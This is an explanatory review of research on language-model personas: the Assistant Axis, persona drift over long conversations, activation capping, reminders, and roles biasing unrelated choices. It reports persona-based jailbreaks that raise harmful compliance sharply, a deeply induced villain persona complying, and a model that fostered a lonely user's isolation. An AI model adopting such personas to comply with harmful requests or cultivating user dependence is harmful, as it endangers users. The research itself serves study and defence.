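Companions are harder to place because no friend or confidant appears in these short lists. Gemma has "romantic" at the far end, but the word could mean a lover or a dreamer. Qwen's third component has caregiver, counsellor and healer at one end and hacker, spy and robot at the other, so a consoling role may differ from a reviewing role on that component even if both are close to the Assistant on the first component.

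Xu and colleagues found a similar arrangement among about 2,000 personas in three smaller models. Teachers, doctors and engineers formed dense clusters, while fictional characters were isolated from one another. They estimate that the personas vary in 15 to 23 independent ways and lie near a curved surface, so the straight line between two personas can pass through regions that contain no personas.

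Danilov and colleagues compared four personas in a small Gemma model: an English teacher, a janitor, a factory robot and a dog. They did this using *features*, which are directions that an auxiliary network extracts from the model's activations and that often match recognisable concepts. Late in the model's processing, the teacher and the default Assistant shared features for tone and subject matter about twice as often as expected by chance. The robot and the Assistant shared them 0.37 times as often.

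### Moving a model along the axis

To test what the axis does, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically took on the job but kept their identity. A "lawyer", for example, would say it was a language model that could offer legal advice. Steering the models away from the Assistant led them to invent new identities. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally named Alibaba as its developer, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to invent nonhuman identities, while Llama invented human and nonhuman ones about equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama began to write mystical, poetic prose.

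The unsteered answers matter more for ordinary use, and they suggest that a model told to be a tutor is usually still the default Assistant doing some tutoring. If so, the student's tutor and her reviewer are more like one character doing two tasks than two separate characters.

A second test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These prompts assigned the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without the personas and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with them. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the rate, mostly because the models gave harmless answers instead. For example, when Llama played a violent eco-extremist, it recommended vandalism without steering and boycotts with it. People want models to be harmless in every role, but these models' harmlessness depended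 partly on how close the role was to the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues had two base models complete the sentence "My job is to". When they steered the models toward the Assistant, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious purpose. The Assistant apparently draws on human helpers in the training text, which may be why the helping roles lie so close to it.

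### Why directions are not compartments

If roles had separate compartments, a change to one would leave the others alone. Separate directions don't guarantee this. Let *a* be the vector for a companion and *t* the vector for a tutor, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Suppose that steering or training adds α · a to the activations *h*. Their position along the tutor direction is then

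(h + α · a) · t = h · t + α · cos θ.

If the companion and tutor vectors are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and a push toward the companion doesn't change the position along the tutor direction. If cos θ is 0.8 (an invented figure), a push of 10 units toward the companion also moves the model 8 units toward the tutor. A space with 19 dimensions can hold at most 19 directions that are all at right angles to one another, so 275 roles that differ mainly within 4 to 19 dimensions must overlap.

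Some traits are nearly independent. According to the textbook, Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for both extremes of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.84), but those for different traits were nearly at right angles. Adding the vectors for "inventive" and "outgoing" raised both openness and extraversion, though extraversion rose much more. Other traits are more closely linked. Beckmann and Butlin note that the vectors of Chen and colleagues, which include evil, sycophancy and hallucination, shift together during fine-tuning. A relational role also combines several traits, and two roles may need the same one, such as patience in a tutor and a companion.

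Overlap alone does not cause leakage, however. Personas use the same internal features at different settings, and a fresh chat resets those settings, so nothing carries over from the previous persona. Sharing features matters only if some settings stay in place, as in one long conversation, or if something changes a feature itself, as fine-tuning can.

Danilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence that personas share machinery. They found that amplifying one feature makes the model validate the user's emotions. This feature was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the default Assistant and from each of the four personas, including the robot and the dog. Most of the messages expressed strong emotion, so some comforting is unsurprising, but a factory robot in a film might well have offered none.

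Personas can share internal machinery and still evaluate the same task differently. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how strongly a model favours a task. For the default Assistant, activations lay far along this direction for creative writing but not for writing a phishing email. For an "evil" persona, they lay far along it for phishing. This difference gives some support to the view that one model can keep roles separate, but both personas used the same direction, so a fault in it could affect both.

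### How differently the personas behave

Positions on the map are only a rough guide to behaviour. Xu and colleagues tested this with groups of three personas: a reference persona, a second that responded similarly to a set of situations, and a third whose responses differed from the reference persona's at least three times as much as the second's did. Straight-line distance between activations correctly identified the more similar persona in 61% to 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Measuring distance along the curved surface raised this to between 66% and 68%.

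It is therefore better to compare the behaviour directly. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models for ranked lists of answers to 100 open-ended questions, such as what the meaning of life is or how to manage a team. Each model answered under five long, invented personality profiles. Wigler and Tsfasman grouped similar answers into concepts, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the model and profile behind a set of lists from those concepts.

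The classifier named the right model in 87.7% of 4,500 cases, against a chance level of about 11%. It was much less accurate at recognising personas. When it compared lists from a single model, it found the right persona 32.3% of the time, against a chance level of 20%. Across all nine models, its accuracy fell to 10.1%. This is below 20% because differences between models dominate the comparison, but it is well above the 2.4% average that the same procedure gave with shuffled persona labels. The personas therefore had a real but small effect. The wording of the profiles does not fully explain it, because accuracy within a model stayed above 28% after Wigler and Tsfasman removed the concepts closest to that wording.

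Lists of ideas leave out tone, where personas may differ most, and the profiles described personalities, not relational roles. The result still suggests that a persona instruction has less effect on a model's ideas than one might expect from how different the characters sound.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation and political views, and had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as each of them. The answers from seven models formed tighter clusters than the answers of 2,058 real Americans. The eighth model's answers were more evenly spread, but most fell outside the human range. When the models rated 131 moral scenarios, a persona's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas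 in 17 of the scenarios.

The models also exaggerated the traits they did express. In each of the models that followed the assigned trait levels most closely, the gap between "high" and "low" personas exceeded d = 6. For comparison, the largest effect of being hired by one side on the forensic experts was d = 0.85. Further role-play training made the populations narrower. After being trained to role-play literary characters, Llama-3.1-8B chose the neutral midpoint for 83.7% of its questionnaire answers. Xiao and colleagues did not test the leading general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

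An assigned persona can thus exaggerate a speaking style while changing little of the content. A companion might be more effusive than a tutor, yet offer much the same ideas and moral views.

Roles can be similar in this way without any leakage between them. A model whose role instructions had no effect could easily pass the separation test, since its "tutor" and its "companion" would be the same from the start. This similarity weakens the optimistic argument because assigning a new role may not give the user a new party to consult. A user who asks the "adviser" for an opinion and then asks the "judge" to check it may get the same opinion, worded more sternly.

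### Prompted, steered and trained personas

A company can give a model a persona through the system prompt, steering or fine-tuning. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on three small models, using 11 personas such as sarcastic, loving and remorseful.

Maiya and colleagues trained the small model in two stages. First, they wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions in line with those statements, and the researchers trained the small model to favor these answers over its own. Second, the small model wrote thousands of reflections on its new character and held conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it further on this text.

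They then tested whether each persona would last by adding instructions to 500 prompts to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. A classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had written each reply. Prompted personas often reverted to the generic Assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the most recognisable on average.

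In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual Assistant manner, and a trained version then replied to the message "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table show how well the classifier recognised the intended persona in that reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows show how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained persona more coherent than a prompted or steered one.

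| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, first training stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompted persona | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steered persona | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The follow-up test resembles a change of role mid-conversation. The context contained an answer in the default Assistant's manner, labelled as the model's own, but the fully trained persona still mostly appeared. The coherence scores are less reliable, because the judge was the model whose answers the small models had learned to imitate. All three models had fewer than 10 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

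A firmer persona can leave the model's standards intact. When a user asked where to buy steroids, Llama declined to help in its original form and in five of its trained personas, though one was sarcastic and another spoke of rivers carving stone. But training can also change the substance of a model's answers. When Maiya and colleagues trained one persona to hide bad advice behind a helpful manner, Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge dropped from 67.4% to 53.9%.

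Beckmann and Butlin similarly distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. In one experiment they cite, the helpful Assistant refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, but a more deeply induced Voldemort persona complied. By this account, most tutors and advisers that exist only in a system prompt are shallow roles played by the same Assistant.

Anyone who wants one model to hold several roles therefore faces a trade-off. A prompted role is easy to remove, as the optimistic argument requires, but a user can also dislodge it easily. A trained persona is harder to dislodge, but it shares its weights with every other role unless the company keeps a second version of the model. Steering might avoid this trade-off, since software can switch a vector on for one role and off for the next without changing the weights. But steering can also damage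 the answers. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama to be sarcastic and asked it about vaccines, it replied with a barely readable string of capitals and hyphens.

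## How a role shifts during a long conversation

A system prompt stays at the top of the context however long a chat runs, but the model may gradually stop following it. *Persona drift* is a change in the persona a model expresses during a conversation when nobody has instructed it to change. For example, the student's tutor has drifted if it has become a companion by the end of the evening without her asking it to.

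There are two main explanations for why a role shifts during a long conversation. The instruction assigning the role may lose influence as more text accumulates after it. Any long conversation should then weaken the role, and the model should fall back on its default Assistant persona. Alternatively, the conversation itself may draw the model toward a different character. In that case the subject should matter more than the length, and even a model with no assigned role could drift. Both explanations could be true. Repeating the instruction should help if it has lost influence, but may not be enough if the conversation keeps drawing the model away.

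### Fading instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. They wrote 100 system prompts whose effects a short program could check, such as "Always reply in French", and gave each copy a different one. After eight rounds of conversation, they went back to each round, replaced one copy's message with a test question, and scored the other copy's new answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's estimate of the probability that the answer was in French.

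In 200 eight-round conversations between copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model followed its instruction less and less as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 also drifted. LLaMA2 also began to follow its partner's instruction, which was not in its own context. For example, a copy told to speak French might become cheerful because its partner was told to be joyful. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the partner's instruction left blank and concluded that this instruction had not caused the drift.

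To explain the loss, they examined the attention mechanism. For each new fragment, the model scores all the earlier fragments, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to weight the information it takes from each fragment. The system prompt's total share is

π(t) = a(t,1) + a(t,2) + … + a(t,P),

where P is the number of fragments in the prompt and a(t,i) is the share that fragment i receives when the context is t fragments long. If the model spread its attention evenly, π(t) would equal P/t. A prompt of 50 fragments would then receive 10% of the attention in a context of 500 fragments and 1% in a context of 5,000.

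A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads. In one head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the prompt's share of attention fell over the conversation, which Li and colleagues call *attention decay*. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. An even spread of attention would have produced a smooth decline, so length alone does not explain the pattern. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for a simplified model, in which the model's own text stays close to the prompt in activation space while the user's text adds new directions that compete with the prompt.

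The finding showed only that attention decay and drift occur together. Li and colleagues therefore tried raising the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its instructions better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in that test score, this method did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better late in a conversation.

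Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the causal claim more directly in models with about 1.5 billion weights or fewer. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same human-written passage and measured how far apart the model's activations were at each point in the passage. Any difference had to come from the prompts. This difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt. Beyond the first few layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference shrinks to about a quarter of its size when the distance grows tenfold.

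Xiang then raised the prompt's attention scores to offset the decline that evenly spread attention would cause. In the last layer of one trained model, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost to an equally long stretch of the passage lowered α only to 0.53. Losing attention to the prompt therefore causes much of the fading, at least in this small model. Boosting the prompt also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 16%.

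This supports Li and colleagues' hypothesis but not their way of measuring it. Xiang found that attention shares are a misleading measure of a prompt's influence, because some fragments attract a lot of attention but carry no information specific to the prompt.

A role can also persist through the text the model has already written in that role. Xiang let the models write freely and gave a classifier only a short stretch of their recent output. After 512 fragments, the classifier could often still identify the prompt's language, but it could no longer detect the prompt's genre or a changed detail. Once a model has started writing in French, its own French text keeps it writing in French, even if the original prompt has little direct influence. A model's earlier replies as a tutor may help keep it in that role in the same way, but after an hour of comforting the user, its most recent replies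 are those of a companion and may reinforce that role instead.

### Drift in newer models

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) looked for drift in seven newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They objected to experiments in which two chatbots talk to each other, because these mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of one model on the other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) supports this concern, suggesting that a model with no human partner may settle into whatever mode its training reinforced most.

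Luz de Araujo and colleagues used fixed lists of user messages. Each model played eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at several points and added test questions there.

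The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and more so when the user wanted ordinary help. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's profile and toward the answers they gave with no persona. Every conversation fit within the model's context, so the persona instruction was still there throughout. One benefit of the fading was that the models refused harmful requests more often. At first, models in character had complied with such requests more often than models without a persona.

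If the instruction were losing influence, the model would likely return to its default persona. But the difference between the two kinds of conversation suggests that content matters too. A model playing a vampire has little opportunity to act differently from the default Assistant when a user asks for shortbread.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) separates the effects of length and content more cleanly, though it measures success at tasks such as coding and arithmetic, not persona. Length alone lowered scores only slightly, from 0.778 when models received the final request in a single message to 0.734 when the request came first and many neutral messages followed. Scores fell to 0.469 when the user kept revising the request over the same number of turns.

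Nor does drift necessarily continue without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open-weight models play customers with set goals, and measured the distance D between their word probabilities and those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They described the change from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t).

Suppose D, a model's distance from GPT-4.1, changes by a + bD each turn. If b is negative, D tends to shrink when it is large, and it settles at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. But these conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a model can differ from GPT-4.1 for reasons unrelated to its goal.

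Some apparent drift may come from vague instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-mini did not fully keep to its goal when the system prompt was loosely worded, but it kept to the goal consistently when the prompt stated the requirement explicitly.

### Conversations that draw a model away

Lu and colleagues gave the three models they studied no system prompt, so any shift in role could not come from a system prompt losing its influence. They repeated the experiment with three other models playing the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case one of them behaved unusually. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems like those people take to therapy, and the nature of AI. For each area, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per area of up to 15 turns each. They then calculated how far the activations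 for each reply lay along the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters.

In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well toward the other end. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

To find out which messages caused the movement, Lu and colleagues converted each of 15,000 user messages into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They used these lists to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, then examined which kinds of message were associated with the highest and lowest positions.

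| Messages that kept the model near the Assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on itself and stop hedging |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

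The meaning of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written and much less on its earlier position. A user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so someone talking about grief tends to send one emotional message after another.

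Lu and colleagues do not establish why coding keeps models stable. A plausible reason is that technical questions call for the kind of answer the default Assistant usually gives, so each new question returns the model to that role. Conversations about loneliness or machine consciousness may instead lead the model to write like a devoted friend or a mystic, both of which are common in its training text.

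One of their case studies fits this explanation. A prompt told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who helps people with insider trading, which moved it far from the Assistant. It moved back to the Assistant after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. This partly supports premise 3 of the optimistic argument, since new text largely replaced the old role, but it took several messages and worked only half the time.

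Distance from the Assistant matters because it correlates with harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. Across their tests, the correlation between the model's position after the first answer and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first answer was near the Assistant end, the model rarely gave a harmful answer to the next request. Farther away, the rate depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

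Drift can also cause harm that nobody intends. In another conversation, a simulated user confided in Qwen and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and did not encourage contact with anyone else. Its position on the axis fell slowly as it became, in effect, an exclusive companion.

### Activation capping

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, a form of steering that acts only when a model strays too far from the Assistant. At each chosen layer, it changes the activations *h* to

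h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, here with length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the activations lie at 12, then min(12 − 10, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. If they lie at 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units along the axis and moves them back to 10.

Lu and colleagues set τ near the average position of the default Assistant's replies and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. They found no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. When they replayed the conversation with the isolated user, the capped model still offered comfort but suggested contact with other people.

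The drawbacks may be greater than these results suggest. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and caps and chose the best using the same kinds of test that they then reported, which tends to make a method look better than it is. The replays also kept the user's messages the same, but a real person would have responded to the new answers. The remedy requires access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a model from another developer usually lacks.

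Capping holds the model close to one character, the default Assistant, so it also does not keep several roles apart. This suits a tutor or an adviser, but if a company wants a companion with a distinct personality, the cap may weaken that personality while reducing the risk.

### Questioning a copy of the session

Coding looked safe in these experiments, but the simulated conversations had at most 15 turns, and the researchers measured only the replies to the user's own requests. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer coding sessions and what happens when the user changes the subject. They used 57 real sessions from 29 donors, recorded in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. Most sessions involved software, and the longest had 2,484 user turns.

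Asking a personal question in the middle of a session could affect everything after it. So Ding and colleagues copied the session up to a given step, asked the question in the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. They could repeat this at many points in the same session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and pattern of turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that it sounded fully like the usual assistant. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language would score 3 for disclaiming any preference and 0 for simply choosing Python.

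The *drift gap* for a model M at step t is the average difference between the two scores:

Δ(t, M) = (1/n) · Σ [J_filler(q) − J_session(q)].

The sum runs over the n questions q, and J is the average score for a question. If a model scores 2.4 after filler and 1.7 after the coding session, the gap is 0.7. This is close to the test for separation in the first section. The coding session is the exposure, and the filler controls for length, as the hour of algebra did in that test.

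Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, mainly by asking five questions about the model as a programmer. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 12 points in the session.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
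| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A model can show a small gap without sounding like the usual assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 talked freely about its tastes even after filler, so the session could change little. Llama 3.3 70B, however, sounded like the usual assistant in both conditions.

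A broader set of 25 questions included some about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?" In six models that drifted, these questions had the largest average gap, at 0.63, while questions about identity, such as the model's name, had a gap of only 0.09. Simple factual questions, such as seven times eight, showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested. Hours of coding thus changed how the models spoke about themselves and the user, but had little effect on their answers about what they were or about simple facts.

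Each question came with a request to set the coding task aside, but the effect remained. At one late point in the session, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 1.1 with the request and 1.18 without it. This is evidence against premise 3, because the earlier work kept most of its influence after an explicit change of subject.

### Early onset and compaction

Much of this shift came early, although the word "drift" suggests gradual change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, which Ding and colleagues tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards.

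When a session becomes too long, the software may replace older text with a summary, a process called *compaction*. Compaction did not reset the persona, even though it removes most of the conversation. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, within the margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance for no meaningful effect.

They also replaced the real session with a shuffled version or an unrelated session, and the gap hardly changed. The shift therefore does not depend on the history a particular user and model share, and seems to be a response to real working conversation in general. The tutor's change in manner might likewise not depend on what the student had confided, though nobody tested that.

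The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across all sessions was about 0.17 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 with five different judges. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted more. Newer models also differ widely, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. In the test of 23 models, a Claude model had written the assistant's side of the session, so the other models were continuing another model's transcript. Ding and colleagues have not tested how far each would drift in a session of its own.

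The scores measure manner of speaking, so they don't show that a hidden self emerges over time. A model that names a favourite language has not necessarily acquired a preference. Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant along the axis from Lu and colleagues. The activations moved as intended, but the answers did not sound more like the usual assistant. The axis and the questions evidently measure different things, which may be why coding looked stable by one method and not by the other.

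A change of manner can still have practical effects. After the real session, the four Claude models tested more often broke an instruction to output one command with no introduction. The session had no such effect when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to produce an exact word or line of code. Drift apparently occurs only when the model has some freedom in how it answers, and a tutor commenting on an essay has plenty.

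### Reminders

As a remedy, Ding and colleagues propose inserting a short exchange of about 78 fragments once before the next question. It reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates a one-line answer to a request for a command. In ten test sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without the reminder and 2.91 with it. The reminder's effect was still strong 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

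A placebo test shows that some of this improvement did not come from the persona. Ding and colleagues inserted exchanges with the same structure but on unrelated topics, such as converting kilometres to metres. These raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so almost any brisk, orderly exchange partly restored the usual manner. On strict formatting tasks, the placebo worked about as well as the reminder (89% and 90% success, compared with 82% for no insertion). Simply stating the reminder's instructions twice, once before the session and once just before the question, gave a score of 2.99.

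The reminder's advantage over the placebo is also less impressive than it looks, because the reminder nearly supplies the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally say it has no favourite language. The reminder also raised Claude Opus 4.1 to 2.77, far above the 0.88 it scored after filler. The reminder therefore acts more as a new instruction about how to talk than as a way to return a model to its earlier state.

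In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested when and how to remind a model of its assigned persona. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The researchers generated 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four models rated the student's behaviour on an 18-item clinical scale from 0 to 54, where higher scores mean stronger symptoms.

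Some conversations received a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, and others received the whole persona description again. These came either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour and wrote a specific correction. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the rate of decline after the second rating, when the reminders could begin to work.

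| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

In Leins and colleagues' study of a simulated student with ADHD, every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Without reminders, the student had lost most of the symptoms by the end of the conversation. Sending a reminder only after drift appeared had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, perhaps because the persona had already slipped by then. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than a short reminder, although the difference was not statistically significant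 when they analysed strong and moderate ADHD separately.

The 87% calls for some caution because the model that wrote the corrections saw the ratings for each item on the scale, and the same scale then measured the result. The corrections could therefore target exactly what the judges would score. Leins and colleagues also tested specific corrections only after drift had appeared, never on a fixed schedule. Still, the result suggests that it helps to tell a model what has changed. For the student's tutor, "you have stopped pointing out errors in her argument" would probably help more than "remember that you are a tutor", but a person or another model would first have to notice the change.

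## How a role affects judgements outside it

In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, knowing which side had hired them changed how forensic experts scored identical files, even without a long conversation. A language model would have the same fault if a friendly role led it to add a point to a student's grade. To look for such effects, researchers keep the task fixed and change something that should not affect the answer, such as a personality trait, an assigned identity, the model's manner or the supposed author of a text.

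### Risk-takers and orange phone cases

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that simulate people. A market researcher might tell such a model to answer as a customer who likes risk, then as one who avoids it, and attribute any difference in the answers to the customer's attitude to risk. This works only if the instruction about risk doesn't change the customer's other tastes.

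In one question, the customer owns two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. The model has to pick the one the customer would use. When Ren and colleagues changed the customer's attitude to risk, the choice of colour could change too. The prompt contained nothing about colour, so the model had to guess, and a changed guess isn't by itself a fault. They therefore added a sentence giving the customer either a strong preference for muted finishes (the *directional* version) or no consistent leaning (the *neutral* version).

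For a question with two options, they measured the effect of the risk instruction as

S = |P(tangerine | likes risk) − P(tangerine | avoids risk)|.

If the model picks tangerine 70% of the time for the risk-taker and 40% for the cautious customer, S is 0.30. This is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. The same measure gave 45 out of 100 in the invented grading example. The choice is neutral if the model picks tangerine equally often for both kinds of customer, even if that is 80% of the time.

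A model that did not follow the instruction about risk would also score 0. Ren and colleagues therefore checked separately that risk-takers still made riskier choices, such as choosing a region with variable sales over one with stable sales. The table shows how often S exceeded 0.15, their threshold for a real effect. Each range covers five open-weight models.

| What the prompt specified about the other trait | 477 constructed situations | 160 newly written questions |
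|---|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0% to 3.6% | 0.3% at most |
| No preference | 37.7% to 76.3% | 51% to 81% |

Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. A model can pass the directional test by picking whatever the prompt names, so passing it doesn't show that the model can keep two traits apart. The neutral test removes that shortcut. In the constructed situations, the shift under neutrality went in the same direction as the shift when the prompt omitted colour in 1,237 of the 1,240 comparisons where both shifts exceeded the threshold, so the sentence about having no preference had left the original association in place.

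The effect extends beyond risk and bright colours. Changing a customer's attitude to time also altered most choices between kinds of sound feedback and between horizontal and vertical layouts. But the effect depends on the model. When the choice was between equally vivid reds and blues, OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B hardly shifted, while Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3.5-9B shifted on more than four-fifths of the 40 questions.

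The same association can distort decisions that matter more than the choice of a phone case, such as where to invest money. Ren and colleagues wrote 60 questions in which the customer chooses between a volatile fund and a stable one. They specified in the prompt that the customer had no colour preference and that the colours of the funds' brochures were random. When the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund had a muted one, the risk-taker chose the volatile fund 95.0 percentage points more often than the cautious customer did. When the colours were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. Three of the five models produced this gap between the two colour arrangements, and the other two showed almost no gap or a slight reversal.

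The models understood the question. They identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, and two of the models with large gaps, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, correctly reported that the customer was neutral about colour at least 97% of the time. Asking a model whether something is relevant is therefore a poor check on whether it affects the answer. The student's tutor could correctly say that her parents' divorce is irrelevant to the essay and still give a different grade because of it.

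### Why "no preference" fails

Ren and colleagues tested two routes by which the risk instruction could affect the choice of colour. Information about risk might mix into the neutral sentence while the model processes the prompt, or the model might draw on the description of risk directly when it compares the two options. Blocking attention along the direct route reduced the shift by 72% to 88%, but blocking the route through the neutral sentence did not reliably reduce it.

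The risk instruction's intended effect also depends on the direct route. When Ren and colleagues blocked the fifth of attention heads that contributed most, the average shift in unrelated choices fell from 0.328 to 0.096, but the instruction also lost about half of its intended effect on risky choices. No level of blocking gave both a small shift in unrelated choices and a strong intended effect in all five models.

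When there is a definite preference for muted colours, the model still draws on the description of risk, but the preference pushes so strongly the other way that risk can hardly change the outcome. The drawback is that, in the constructed situations, this opposing preference also reduced the risk instruction's effect on risky choices in Qwen3-32B to 82% of its former size.

Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues tried paraphrases of the neutral sentence, explicit limits on what the persona covered, prohibitions and detailed life stories. With the life stories, the risk instruction still affected between 40.5% and 71.1% of the constructed situations. The most successful repair stated the scope of the instruction and added a default to make ordinary choices in everything else. But the default tells the model which option to favour, so the customer is no longer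 neutral.

They also tested this repair in ten-turn conversations with eight models that they could query but not inspect. It reduced the unwanted shift in all eight, but only three kept the shift below 0.05 at every measured turn while retaining at least 90% of the instruction's intended effect.

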